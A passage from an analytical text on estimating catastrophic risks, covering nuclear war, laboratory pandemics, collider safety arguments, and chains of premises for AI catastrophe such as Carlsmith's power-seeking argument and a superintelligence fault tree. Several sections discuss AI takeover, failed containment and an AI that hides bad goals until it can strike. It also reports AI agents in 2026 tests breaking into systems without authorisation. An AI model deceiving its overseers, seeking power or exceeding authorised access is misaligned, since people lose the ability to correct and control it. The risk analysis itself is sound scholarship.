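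The engineer Martin Hellman tried to do better by breaking the path to war into steps. As Beard and colleagues describe it, he estimated the risk from a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as the product of four probabilities. He put the chance of an event that could start such a crisis at about 6% a year, and assumed that a third of those events would lead to one. He gave the crisis a 10% to 50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and gave the first use a 10% to 50% chance of leading to full-scale war:

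- low: 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002, or 0.02% a year
- high: 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5% a year

Cold War history offers some evidence for the first two numbers but almost none for the last two, since no crisis between nuclear powers has led to nuclear use. The whole 25-fold range comes from those last two numbers. The result also covers only one pathway, so the risk of a war that began with a false alarm would have to be added. Beard and colleagues add that Hellman openly selected his evidence to avoid appearing "alarmist".

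Much of the disagreement about such numbers comes from how analysts interpret near misses. An analyst who sees the Cuban missile crisis as a war that almost happened will raise the estimate, while one who sees it as evidence that leaders avoid war even when it is close will lower it. Gordon Woo, whose work Beard and colleagues discuss, argues for sometimes counting near misses because a historical record is likely to contain too few very rare events.

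Analysts can also ask forecasters. In January 2024, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 29% chance that someone would detonate a nuclear weapon as an act of war before 2050, or about 1.3% a year. A single bomb would count, whereas Hellman estimated the chance of a full-scale war.

Willis and colleagues report that estimates of the chance of a nuclear war this century run from negligible to more than 80%. Fairly small differences in the yearly rate can produce much of that spread. Hellman's range of yearly rates compounds to between 2% and 39% over 100 years, and a rate of 1.6% a year compounds to 80%. These calculations assume a constant rate, but Willis and colleagues point out that the risk can change rapidly because it depends on human decision-makers. A yearly probability from 2024 is therefore conditional on that year's governments, arsenals and disputes.

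### Laboratory pandemics: one in a thousand years or one in 33 billion

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam announced that it had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in influenza research. Critics feared that such a virus could escape and start a pandemic. In 2014 the US government paused new funding for such experiments.

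Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and offered a sample calculation. They began with reports from American laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. Workers there had caught four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year for each laboratory. Simulations put the chance that an infected worker would start a global outbreak at 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives

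0.2% × 5% = 0.01% and 0.2% × 60% = 0.12%,

which they round to a range of 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year. The upper end is one pandemic for every thousand years that a laboratory does this work.

They then estimated deaths by multiplying the share of people a pandemic infects (24% to 38%), a world population of 7 billion and a fatality rate of 1% to 60%. They give a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion. The lower end looks like an error, because 0.24 × 7 billion × 0.01 is about 17 million, and only a number of that size fits their minimum of 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year.

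In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier (2015) used the same infection reports to estimate the risk at his own facility, which had ten workers. He expected an infection to spread to others less than once in 33 billion years. That rate is about 40 million times lower per laboratory than Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures. They went through his reasons one by one in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015).

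| Fouchier's adjustment | Lowers the risk by a factor of | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Count only infections with viruses (the reports contain none), and only ten workers | 14 | A record of zero does not show that the rate is near zero |
| Airtight cabinets, training, work in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccination of staff | 3 | For many pathogens, the 0.2% already reflects vaccinated workers |
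| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | The 0.2% often reflects treatment too, and somebody has to notice the exposure |
| A vaccinated and treated worker sheds less virus | 100 | The clinical evidence suggests 5 to 8 |
| Quarantine | 100 | No data support the number, and somebody has to notice the infection in time |
| The virus has adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | Researchers justified the ferret studies as a guide to human pandemics |

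The factors of 10, 100 and 100 multiply to 100,000. Fouchier had reasons for them. For example, a quarantined worker might meet one other person in five days instead of about a hundred. But he had not measured how much any of the three reduced the risk in his laboratory, and he called the factor of 10 an assumption.

The record in the first row leaves the infection rate uncertain. By the 3/n rule, no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a rate of up to 0.15% a year, not far below the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby started from.

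Several of the safeguards can also fail together. The two factors of 100 cut the chance of spread by a factor of 10,000 if both safeguards work every time. Suppose instead that one infection in ten goes unnoticed and spreads as freely as it would without them. The remaining risk is then 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 1, or about a tenth of the risk without the two safeguards, and Fouchier's final figure rises a thousandfold. Unnoticed failures are plausible. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in which staff moved dangerous material out of high containment because they wrongly believed it was safe.

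Fouchier was right that a purpose-built facility should be safer than the average laboratory, and his critics agreed that an assessment should give it some credit. But the lower risk figure, 33 billion years, applies only if every precaution works as intended, while the higher one describes a typical laboratory of its class. If one has to choose, the higher figure is the better starting point, since real accidents often involve a precaution that failed. Lipsitch and Inglesby acknowledge, however, that it does not account for extra safeguards and that it may be too low because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other safety levels.

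Neither side's calculation included theft or deliberate release. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of such experiments, notes that biosecurity risks have long been considered especially hard to estimate, partly because malicious people are unpredictable. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific later judged that deliberate misuse was about as serious a risk as accidents. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon put the chance of a pandemic from an accident in American research of this kind at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. Doubling that to include misuse, and multiplying by four because perhaps a quarter of the research takes place in the United States, gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year for the world.

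*Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) counts 14 laboratories that were working in 2017 on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. If each had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic in a year, together they would have had a 0.14% to 1.4% chance. These figures overlap with the earlier estimate, but the agreement is only modest support because both calculations rely on similar records and assumptions.

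The record of laboratory accidents is incomplete. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler et al., 2013) notes that American laboratories filed 639 reports of possible releases from 2004 to 2010. Eleven involved infections, none of which killed anyone or spread to another person. Elsewhere, laboratory accidents have started small outbreaks, including smallpox in Birmingham in the 1970s and SARS in Asia in 2003 and 2004. Analysts therefore have some evidence on how often workers become infected, but little on how often an engineered influenza virus would then spread.

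### Particle colliders: when the argument is the weakest part

A particle collider smashes beams of particles together at nearly the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva started running, some people worried that the collisions could destroy the Earth. They feared that a collision might create a black hole, a clump of "strange matter" that converted ordinary matter into more of itself, or a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that expanded at the speed of light.

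The main reassurance is that the Moon and the stars have survived billions of years of being struck by cosmic rays, particles from space, many of which have far more energy than a collider can reach. Physicists used this fact to calculate an upper limit of 2 in a billion on the chance of a strange-matter disaster for each year that RHIC ran. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk.

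Ord and colleagues used the colliders as the test case for their warning, described earlier, that a calculated risk assumes a sound argument. If X is the disaster and A is the soundness of the safety argument, the published limit is only P(X|A). The RHIC argument needed about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%. Suppose a mistake would leave a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. Taking the published limit at its full value,

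P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A) = 2 × 10⁻⁹ × 0.997 + 10⁻⁶ × 0.003 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁹

More than half of the total now comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the chance of disaster after a mistake were one in a thousand, the total would be about 3 in a million, 1,500 times the published limit. If the physicists had written zero instead of a figure like 10⁻⁴⁰, the total would be practically the same, because the risk from a mistake would not change.

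An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations, and Ord and colleagues give examples of each. Lord Kelvin's theory was incomplete when he calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb exploded with 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

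Five years after RHIC started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the RHIC argument that the experts had missed. People can only ever find themselves on a planet that has survived, even in a universe where such disasters are common, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this by using estimates of when planets formed, and still concluded that the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion a year.

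Physicists can also make the chance of a mistake matter less by giving several independent arguments. They did this for black holes in the safety case for the LHC. They first argued that any black hole would evaporate at once. If it did not, it should still keep its electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones. If that argument failed too, the survival of dense stars would show that black holes could not swallow the Earth quickly. If each argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the three were fully independent, the chance of all three being wrong would be 1 in a billion. However, the arguments share authors and much of their physics, so they are unlikely to be fully independent.

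Ord and colleagues still wanted more analysis before the LHC ran. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, keeping expected deaths below 1,000 would require a chance of disaster below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a probability that low without an argument for it.

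A sceptic may object that by this logic nobody could safely drop a pencil, since any proof that it is harmless could be wrong. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to do so and the two risks cancel out. That works for pencils, but the risk from colliders depends heavily on P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, and they concede that nobody has much idea what it is. If it were one in a trillion, the risk would be negligible even if the argument were badly flawed. They give good reason to distrust 10⁻⁹ as a statement of the risk, but they do not establish that the true risk is higher.

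### How much experience stands behind each figure

Risk calculations for nuclear power can be checked against its operating record, which has contradicted them to some extent. Nuclear war has only a partial record, which includes several crises and false alarms but no evidence of what usually happens after one nuclear power first uses a nuclear weapon against another. In the dispute over engineered influenza, both sides accepted the same infection reports and disagreed mostly about later steps in the chain, which nobody had observed often enough to measure.

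Risk estimates for particle colliders rest on physical theory and astronomers' observations of stars, since there is no accident record to use. Safe operation would add very little evidence, because ten years without a disaster would rule out only yearly risks above about 26%, even before considering that nobody would be left to record a disaster.

The smallest risk figures tend to have the least direct experience behind them. Accidents have partly tested the core damage frequencies estimated for nuclear reactors, but collider risk estimates rest on theoretical arguments. An analyst who compares an AI estimate with a collider estimate is therefore comparing two theoretical arguments, and the chance of an error in either may be larger than the smaller of the two estimates.

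## How is a chain of conditions turned into one probability?

Hellman's estimate for nuclear war and Lipsitch and Inglesby's for laboratory pandemics both multiply the probabilities of successive steps. The rule that allows this is the *chain rule* of probability. For events A₁ to Aₙ,

P(all of them happen) = P(A₁) × P(A₂|A₁) × P(A₃|A₁ and A₂) × … × P(Aₙ|all the earlier ones)

The first factor is an ordinary probability and every later one is a conditional estimate. Their product is unconditional.

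The events don't have to be independent. Sienicki and Sienicki call the multiplication rule an accounting identity because it holds for any events and gives no reason to trust the numbers that go into it. But the analyst has to estimate each probability assuming that all the earlier events have happened. In the invented nuclear plant, each generator failed to start 2% of the time. If the first fails, the switchgear they share may be at fault, so the chance that the second fails too is nearly 5%.

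Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against multiplying estimates that are each conditional on the same catastrophe but not on one another. Suppose that after a catastrophe humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding each of three outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse and a permanent loss of power. Multiplying gives a 51% chance of avoiding all three, but this assumes that the three are independent once the catastrophe has happened. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

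### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain of this kind for AI comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Carlsmith (2021) wrote for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in April 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. It concerns AI systems that try to gain and keep power because power helps with almost any goal. These systems have three properties: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand what power over people would let them do. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

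Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
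| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5%. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that don't fit all six premises, which the product leaves out. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but the updated report keeps the old numbers for the premises.

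The same six numbers also give much larger conditional estimates. If the first three premises are true, the probability of an existential catastrophe is the product of the remaining three, about 25%. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, the probability is 0.40 × 0.95, or 38%. A scenario study that started from that damage could report 38% and be fully consistent with Carlsmith's estimates.

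He asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he assigned low and high values to every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% "depending on my mood". He also pointed out that most of the people he discussed the subject with already worried about it.

According to *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* (2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, the report's reviewers put their own numbers into the argument and got answers that differed by a factor of about a million. In 2023 a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, put the probability that all six premises are true at 1%.

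The superforecasters thought the dangerous situation was more likely than Carlsmith did, but that a catastrophe arising from it was far less likely. Their total doesn't show this. They gave the first three premises 80%, 90% and 58%, which multiply to 42%, twice his figure. They gave the last three 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his. The sixth premise is also partly a moral question about how bad an AI takeover would be, which forecasting skill doesn't settle.

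### The multiple-stage fallacy

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named one way such calculations go wrong the "multiple-stage fallacy". Carlsmith listed the main parts of this objection in his report. People find it hard to properly imagine that the earlier premises have come true. They also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so every extra premise lowers the product. And the conclusion can be true even if one of the premises is false.

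In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, worried that Carlsmith's 5% estimate came mostly from the form of the argument. He observed that people who try to look reasonably uncertain drift towards 50% at each step. Three such steps give 1 in 8, or 12.5%, and six give 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's estimate lies between the two.

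Soares illustrates the fallacy with an article by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the 2016 Republican nomination. Trump won the nomination. Anyone who saw him survive the first few stages should have concluded that something, such as a talent for campaigning, was helping him and would probably help him in the later stages too.

AI forecasts could have a hidden common cause of the same kind. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which splits the risk into four probabilities instead of six, describes two camps of experts. One sees AI as a tool that people can control and the other sees it as an agent that they can't. Suppose an analyst thinks each camp has a 50% chance of being right. If AI is a controllable tool, each of three steps towards disaster has a 10% chance, and if it is an uncontrollable agent, each has a 90% chance. Each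 step then looks like a 50% chance when taken alone, and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. But the correct probability that all three happen is

0.5 × 0.1³ + 0.5 × 0.9³ = 36.5%,

almost three times as high. The chain rule gives the same answer if the analyst uses it correctly. The first step has a 50% chance. If it happens, the pessimistic camp is probably right, so the second step has an 82% chance and the third about 89%.

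Leaving out other routes also lowers the total. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives of the second premise. Sienicki and Sienicki add that people could permanently lose control over their future through gradual changes in institutions, without a catastrophe.

Soares's own probabilities for the six premises were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He had given 85%, 95% and 95% for a three-premise version, which multiply to 77%. He took the gap as a sign that he, too, had not fully allowed for the fallacy.

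Soares also showed how to build a chain that favours the opposite conclusion. Suppose humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and handle it competently. If these conditions have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% (illustrative numbers, not Soares's own), the chance of survival is 22.5% and the chance of disaster is 77.5%. In Cappelen and colleagues' survival stories, by contrast, any one of four safeguards is enough to save humanity.

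### How good are the replies?

Carlsmith replied to Soares in comments on the same page that some claims require many separate things to happen. For example, it is correct to multiply small numbers if someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then get hit by lightning while a shark is eating you. He added that an argument with few premises can hide how much has to happen. He thought his own argument needed at least three separate claims: that advanced AI arrives by 2070, that aligning it is hard, and that people fail to align it.

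He also doubted that he had missed many routes to catastrophe. Almost any scenario in which AI takes power from humanity includes a trillion dollars of damage, and most include strong incentives and a hard technical problem. Some of the premises also have no obvious common cause, since how hard AI is to align has little to do with when it arrives. He accepted that very rapid progress or a generally incompetent civilisation could make several premises more or less likely together.

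He replied to the survival chain that humanity might survive even if not all three conditions were met. If it had a 30% chance of surviving when at least one was missing, its total chance of survival would be 22.5% + 0.30 × 77.5%, or about 46%, which is about twice the chain's figure. So a risk estimate can be too high or too low if it leaves out routes to survival or catastrophe.

Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defended the method more generally. He had used it to estimate whether cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work, and Yudkowsky had cited the calculation as an example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the steps before it and that he could see only one plausible route to success. He also wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the probability had been high enough, so he was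 not looking for reasons to doubt it. He conceded that nobody can fully adjust their beliefs to a surprise that hasn't happened, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

Kaufman also pointed out that businesses successfully use the method to predict how many people will complete a series of steps. This is weak evidence that it works for AI, because a business can watch thousands of people go through each step, much as engineers can count failed pumps. Nobody can collect such data for Carlsmith's premises.

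One way to test for the fallacy is to ask for the final probability directly and compare it with the product. Carlsmith tried something similar with a three-premise version, which gave 65% × 35% × 20%, or just under 5%. This is mildly reassuring, though he admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. The superforecasters' results are less reassuring, because their six medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave when asked directly. Some of the gap may come from the way medians combine, but Soares would predict a gap in this direction.

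A person who estimates 1% directly and 0.2% by multiplication learns from the test that the two answers are inconsistent, but not which is right, and has to decide which numbers to change. Soares gives good reasons to expect a long chain to give too low a probability, but they aren't enough to raise a reader's estimate from 5% to 69%. The reader would also have to share his view that the technical problem is very hard.

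### How much small changes matter

Modest changes to the probability of every premise have a large combined effect. The next table lowers or raises each of Carlsmith's probabilities by ten percentage points, except that the last can rise by only five.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 10 points lower | Carlsmith | Carlsmith, 10 points higher | Soares | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible to build | 55% | 65% | 75% | 85% | 80% |
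| 2. Incentives | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| 3. Hard to align | 30% | 40% | 50% | 90% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 55% | 65% | 75% | 95% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent loss of power | 30% | 40% | 50% | 95% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 85% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| **Product** | **1.6%** | **5.1%** | **12.7%** | **69%** | **0.2%** |

Few people could say whether their confidence in the third premise is 40% or 50%, yet changes of that size across the whole chain can put the final probability anywhere from 1.6% to 12.7%. A ten-point change matters most when a premise's probability is low. Raising only the third premise from 40% to 50% brings the final probability to 6.4%, while raising only the second from 80% to 90% brings it to 5.8%.

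### From an unconditional figure back to a conditional one

The conversion also works in reverse. To get the probability of a catastrophe C given a condition G, divide the probability that both happen by the probability of the condition:

P(C|G) = P(C and G) / P(G)

The 2023 contest entry used this method to estimate the risk given artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In May 2023, Metaculus users gave a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100. They gave a 46% chance that such a catastrophe, if it occurred, would be due to an AI failure. The entry multiplied these to get a 17% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. It then divided 17% by a 65% chance of AGI by 2070, taken from a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, to get 26%.

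But the 17% is P(C), and the formula requires P(C and G). The two are equal only if an AI catastrophe requires someone to build AGI by 2070. The entry doesn't state this assumption, which is doubtful. A less general system could cause a catastrophe, for example by giving a false warning of a nuclear attack. Or someone could build AGI in 2080 and lose control of it in 2090, which would count towards the 17% but not towards the 65%.

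If a fifth of the 17% came from futures like these, only 14% would be left to divide, and the conditional estimate would fall to about 21%. With these inputs, 26% is therefore the highest possible answer rather than the most likely one. The entry also gives the chance of AGI as *more* than 65%, and a larger divisor would lower the result too. Dividing the full 17% by 85%, for example, gives 20%.

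Another problem is that the 17% came from Metaculus users and the 65% from Cotra's model. If those users thought AGI by 2070 was 90% likely, their forecast would imply a conditional risk of at most 19%.

The entry then estimates that a loss of control would be responsible for 35% of AGI catastrophes and that humanity would never recover from about 63% of those. Multiplying these by the 26% gives 5.7%, the probability, given AGI by 2070, that a loss of control leads to an existential catastrophe. The entry mislabels this as the probability of existential catastrophe *given* a loss of control, which would mean that humanity usually recovers. Its own estimate for catastrophes that have already resulted from a loss of control is the 63%, eleven times as high.

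It also finds that its total for all AGI-related existential catastrophes, 11.7%, "compares well" with Carlsmith's figure of more than 10% and with 12% from Metaculus. But only the 11.7% assumes AGI by 2070. Multiplying it by the 65% chance of AGI by then gives 7.6%, which is lower than both.

*The Economics of p(doom)* reports that in March 2026 Metaculus users put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI responsible for about 3 percentage points. That is a quarter of the 12% in the contest entry, but the entry calculated its figure from three separate questions, so the drop since then may not mean that forecasters changed their minds. Whether the estimate was conditional on AGI would also matter less for the 3%. If the chance of AGI by 2100 were 90%, dividing by it would raise the 3% only to 3.3%.

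### When a condition comes true

Once a condition is known to have been met, its probability becomes 1. If Carlsmith's first premise were known to be true, and nothing else changed, his estimate would rise from 5.1% to 5.1% / 0.65 = 7.9%. If the second were known to be true as well, it would rise to 9.9%.

The 7.9% was always his conditional estimate, and his unconditional estimate now equals it. He could have predicted this, because a 65% chance of ending up at 7.9% and a 35% chance of ending up at zero average out to the 5.1% he started with.

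In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith described people who became much more worried about AI after trying a new model such as GPT-4. He thought this made sense if they hadn't expected AI to improve so much so soon. But someone who already gave the first premise a 95% chance should raise their overall probability by only about a twentieth if that premise comes true.

A condition rarely comes true all at once. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the top level in the company's safety framework. Hacking is one of the tasks Carlsmith lists as giving significant power, so the announcement is good evidence for part of his first premise. But OpenAI set the threshold for its own purposes, and reaching it does not show that the model also has the strategic awareness his definition requires. A reader might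 reasonably raise the probability of the first premise from 65% to 90%, which would bring the product to 7.1%.

The reader then has to reconsider the later premises, because the news also concerns when APS systems will arrive. Carlsmith gave the third premise 40% partly because "50 years is a long time to make progress" on controlling AI. If APS systems arrive in the 2020s, researchers will have had far less time. Soares also said he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070. With the first premise at 90%, raising the third to 50% gives a total of 8.9%. But a reader who thinks research on controlling AI has gone better than expected might lower the third premise to 30%, which gives 5.3%, close to the original total.

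Whether a "loss of control" has already happened depends on what the phrase means. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems without authorisation during tests. If it means that an AI system does something harmful that its developers did not authorise, then it has happened. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires much more. Deployed systems must seek power and cause more than $1 trillion in damage, which he compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas. The disclosed attacks did far less damage than that. His fifth premise also requires the loss of control to be permanent.

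Carlsmith expected a good number of such "warning shots" before any disaster on the scale the fourth premise describes, and he gave that premise only 65% partly because people might respond to them well. The incidents are some evidence for the third premise, since developers do build useful systems that misbehave. Their effect on the fourth depends on what developers and governments do next.

An analyst who starts from a loss of control has to define it the same way throughout. In the first worked example, the hazard had a 5% chance of arising, and catastrophe had a 20% chance if it did. The 2026 incidents would justify changing the 5% to 100%, and so putting the risk of catastrophe at 20%, only if the 20% was the chance of catastrophe after incidents that small. If the 20% assumed a system that people could not shut down, the incidents might justify raising the 5%, but that condition has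 still not been met.

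## How are several scenarios combined, and how is AI's share of a risk counted?

The chain rule gives the probability of one scenario. But many scenarios could lead to a catastrophe, and an analyst who adds up their probabilities may count the same disaster more than once.

Suppose scenarios A, B and C would each kill at least a million people, and have probabilities of 2%, 1% and 0.5% over the next 25 years. The chance that at least one of them happens depends on how they overlap:

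- If no two of them can both happen, the probabilities add up: 2% + 1% + 0.5% = 3.5%.
- If they are independent, the analyst multiplies the chances of avoiding each one and subtracts the result from 1: 1 − (0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995) = 3.47%.
- If they are nested, so that C happens only as part of B and B only as part of A, the total is 2%.

Scenarios on a list of dangers can easily be nested. For example, scenario A might be that an engineered pathogen is released, B that terrorists release one, and C that terrorists release one that an AI helped design.

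The total is always between the largest of the three probabilities and their sum, so here it is between 2% and 3.5%, however much the scenarios overlap.

That range gets much wider when there are many scenarios with high probabilities. The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave each of 18 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. If each probability were exactly 10%, their sum would be 180%, which is impossible as an overall probability. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the catastrophes were independent, and 10% if they all happened together or not at all. Calculating an overall risk from those 18 answers requires knowing how the risks overlap.

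### Shared causes and missing scenarios

Suppose A, B and C can happen only if AI developers race one another and neglect safety, and that such a race has a 10% chance. During a race, the three scenarios are independent and have probabilities of 20%, 10% and 5%. Each then has the same overall probability as before, but the chance of at least one is

0.1 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95) = 3.16%,

slightly lower than if they had no cause in common. The chance of two or more, however, rises from about 0.035% to 0.33%. That could matter a great deal, because a world that can recover from one catastrophe may not be able to recover from two.

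When any one of several scenarios is enough for a catastrophe, a shared cause makes it a little less likely that at least one happens. This is the opposite of its effect in a chain such as Carlsmith's, discussed in the last section, where every step has to happen and a shared cause makes the catastrophe more likely.

The total also leaves out any scenario that isn't on the list. An analyst who thinks A, B and C make up three quarters of the risk would divide 3.47% by 0.75 and get 4.6%. That fraction is a guess, but an analyst who makes no adjustment is in effect guessing that the list is complete.

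Lohn would show the unknown part separately, using three numbers that add up to 1. For instance, an analyst might assign 0.035 to a catastrophe, 0.8 to no catastrophe and 0.165 to ignorance. The evidence then gives a catastrophe only 3.5% support, which Lohn calls "Belief", but allows up to 20%, which he calls "Plausibility". This is more informative than 4.6% because it shows how much of the answer comes from ignorance, though it is harder to compare with an ordinary probability for another technology.

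### A fault tree for superintelligence

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) presents a fault tree for one kind of AI disaster. In this scenario, people build a "seed AI" that repeatedly improves itself until it is far more intelligent than humans. It becomes powerful enough to take over the world and then causes a global catastrophe.

The catastrophe is at the top of the tree, and six conditions sit below it, joined by an AND gate, so all six must hold. Barrett and Baum gave the conditions no probabilities because they thought that doing so rigorously would take much more research. Later that year, in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) tried out some probabilities based on a disagreement between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.

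| Condition | Bostrom's view | Goertzel's view | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An AI can reach superintelligence by improving itself | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2. Someone builds a seed AI and it starts improving itself | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3. Containment fails | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| 4. People fail to give the AI safe goals | 90% | 40% | 55% |
| 5. The AI does not develop safe goals by itself | 95% | 50% | 90.5% |
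| 6. Nothing deters it from acting on its goals | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **All six** | **51%** | **10%** | **25%** |

Baum and colleagues chose all these numbers themselves, including those for Bostrom and Goertzel. On the third condition, Bostrom argues that an AI with bad goals might behave well until it is strong enough to strike. Goertzel expects it to give itself away first, because a web of lies soon gets very complicated. Baum and colleagues found Goertzel more convincing and gave his view 90% of the weight. On the fifth condition, they gave 90% of the weight to Bostrom's view that an AI would try to keep whatever goals it had.

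The 25% is a conditional estimate, although the paper presents it as the probability of a superintelligence catastrophe. Baum and colleagues set the first, second and sixth conditions to 100% for convenience and admit that this was unjustified, especially for the second. If a seed AI had a 10% chance of being built and starting to improve itself, the probability of catastrophe would be 2.5%.

Averaging the estimates for each condition separately also misses any cause the conditions share. Suppose an observer thinks Bostrom and Goertzel are equally likely to be right. Averaging their estimates for each condition gives a total of 26%. But if the same person is right about every condition, the observer should average their two totals instead, which gives 31%.

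Below the six conditions, the tree has many OR gates, where any one cause is enough. For example, the seed AI could be a new design or a digital copy of a human brain. Barrett and Baum also add branches labelled "other" for designs and failures they haven't thought of.

Barrett and Baum sometimes did not know whether to use an AND gate or an OR gate. They list four safety measures that developers could build into an AI before it starts improving itself, including safe goals and a way to keep those goals stable. Any one of the four might be enough, or the AI might need all of them. If each measure has a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others, the overall chance of failure is 6.25% if any one is enough and 93.75% if all four are needed. They labelled the gate "AND/OR?" and suggested giving each version a probability.

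OR and AND gates are easy to mix up. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on an AI's self-improvement fail *or* if people fail to contain the resulting superintelligence, but in the next sentence they say that both have to happen. If each failure had an independent 50% chance, the chance that containment fails would be 75% under the first version and 25% under the second.

A safety measure can also affect two conditions at once. Cutting an AI off from the outside world makes it easier to contain, but Baum and colleagues point out that it may make it harder for the AI to learn what people value. Suppose isolation lowers the chance that containment fails from 50% to 30% and raises the chance of unsafe goals from 40% to 60%. The product falls only from 20% to 18%. An analyst who changed the containment figure alone would get 12% and greatly overstate the benefit.

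### Broad bands for an open-ended system

A fault tree works best when engineers know a system's parts and how each can fail. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, argue that modern AI fits this description poorly. Engineers cannot divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and the system may develop ways to fail that its designers never considered. The paper compares modelling such a system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

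Their method therefore starts with a broad search for hazards. According to Jackson and colleagues, assessors work through four categories:

- **Capabilities:** what the system can do, such as writing software.
- **Domain knowledge:** what it knows about dangerous subjects.
- **Affordances:** what its surroundings allow it to do, such as using the internet.
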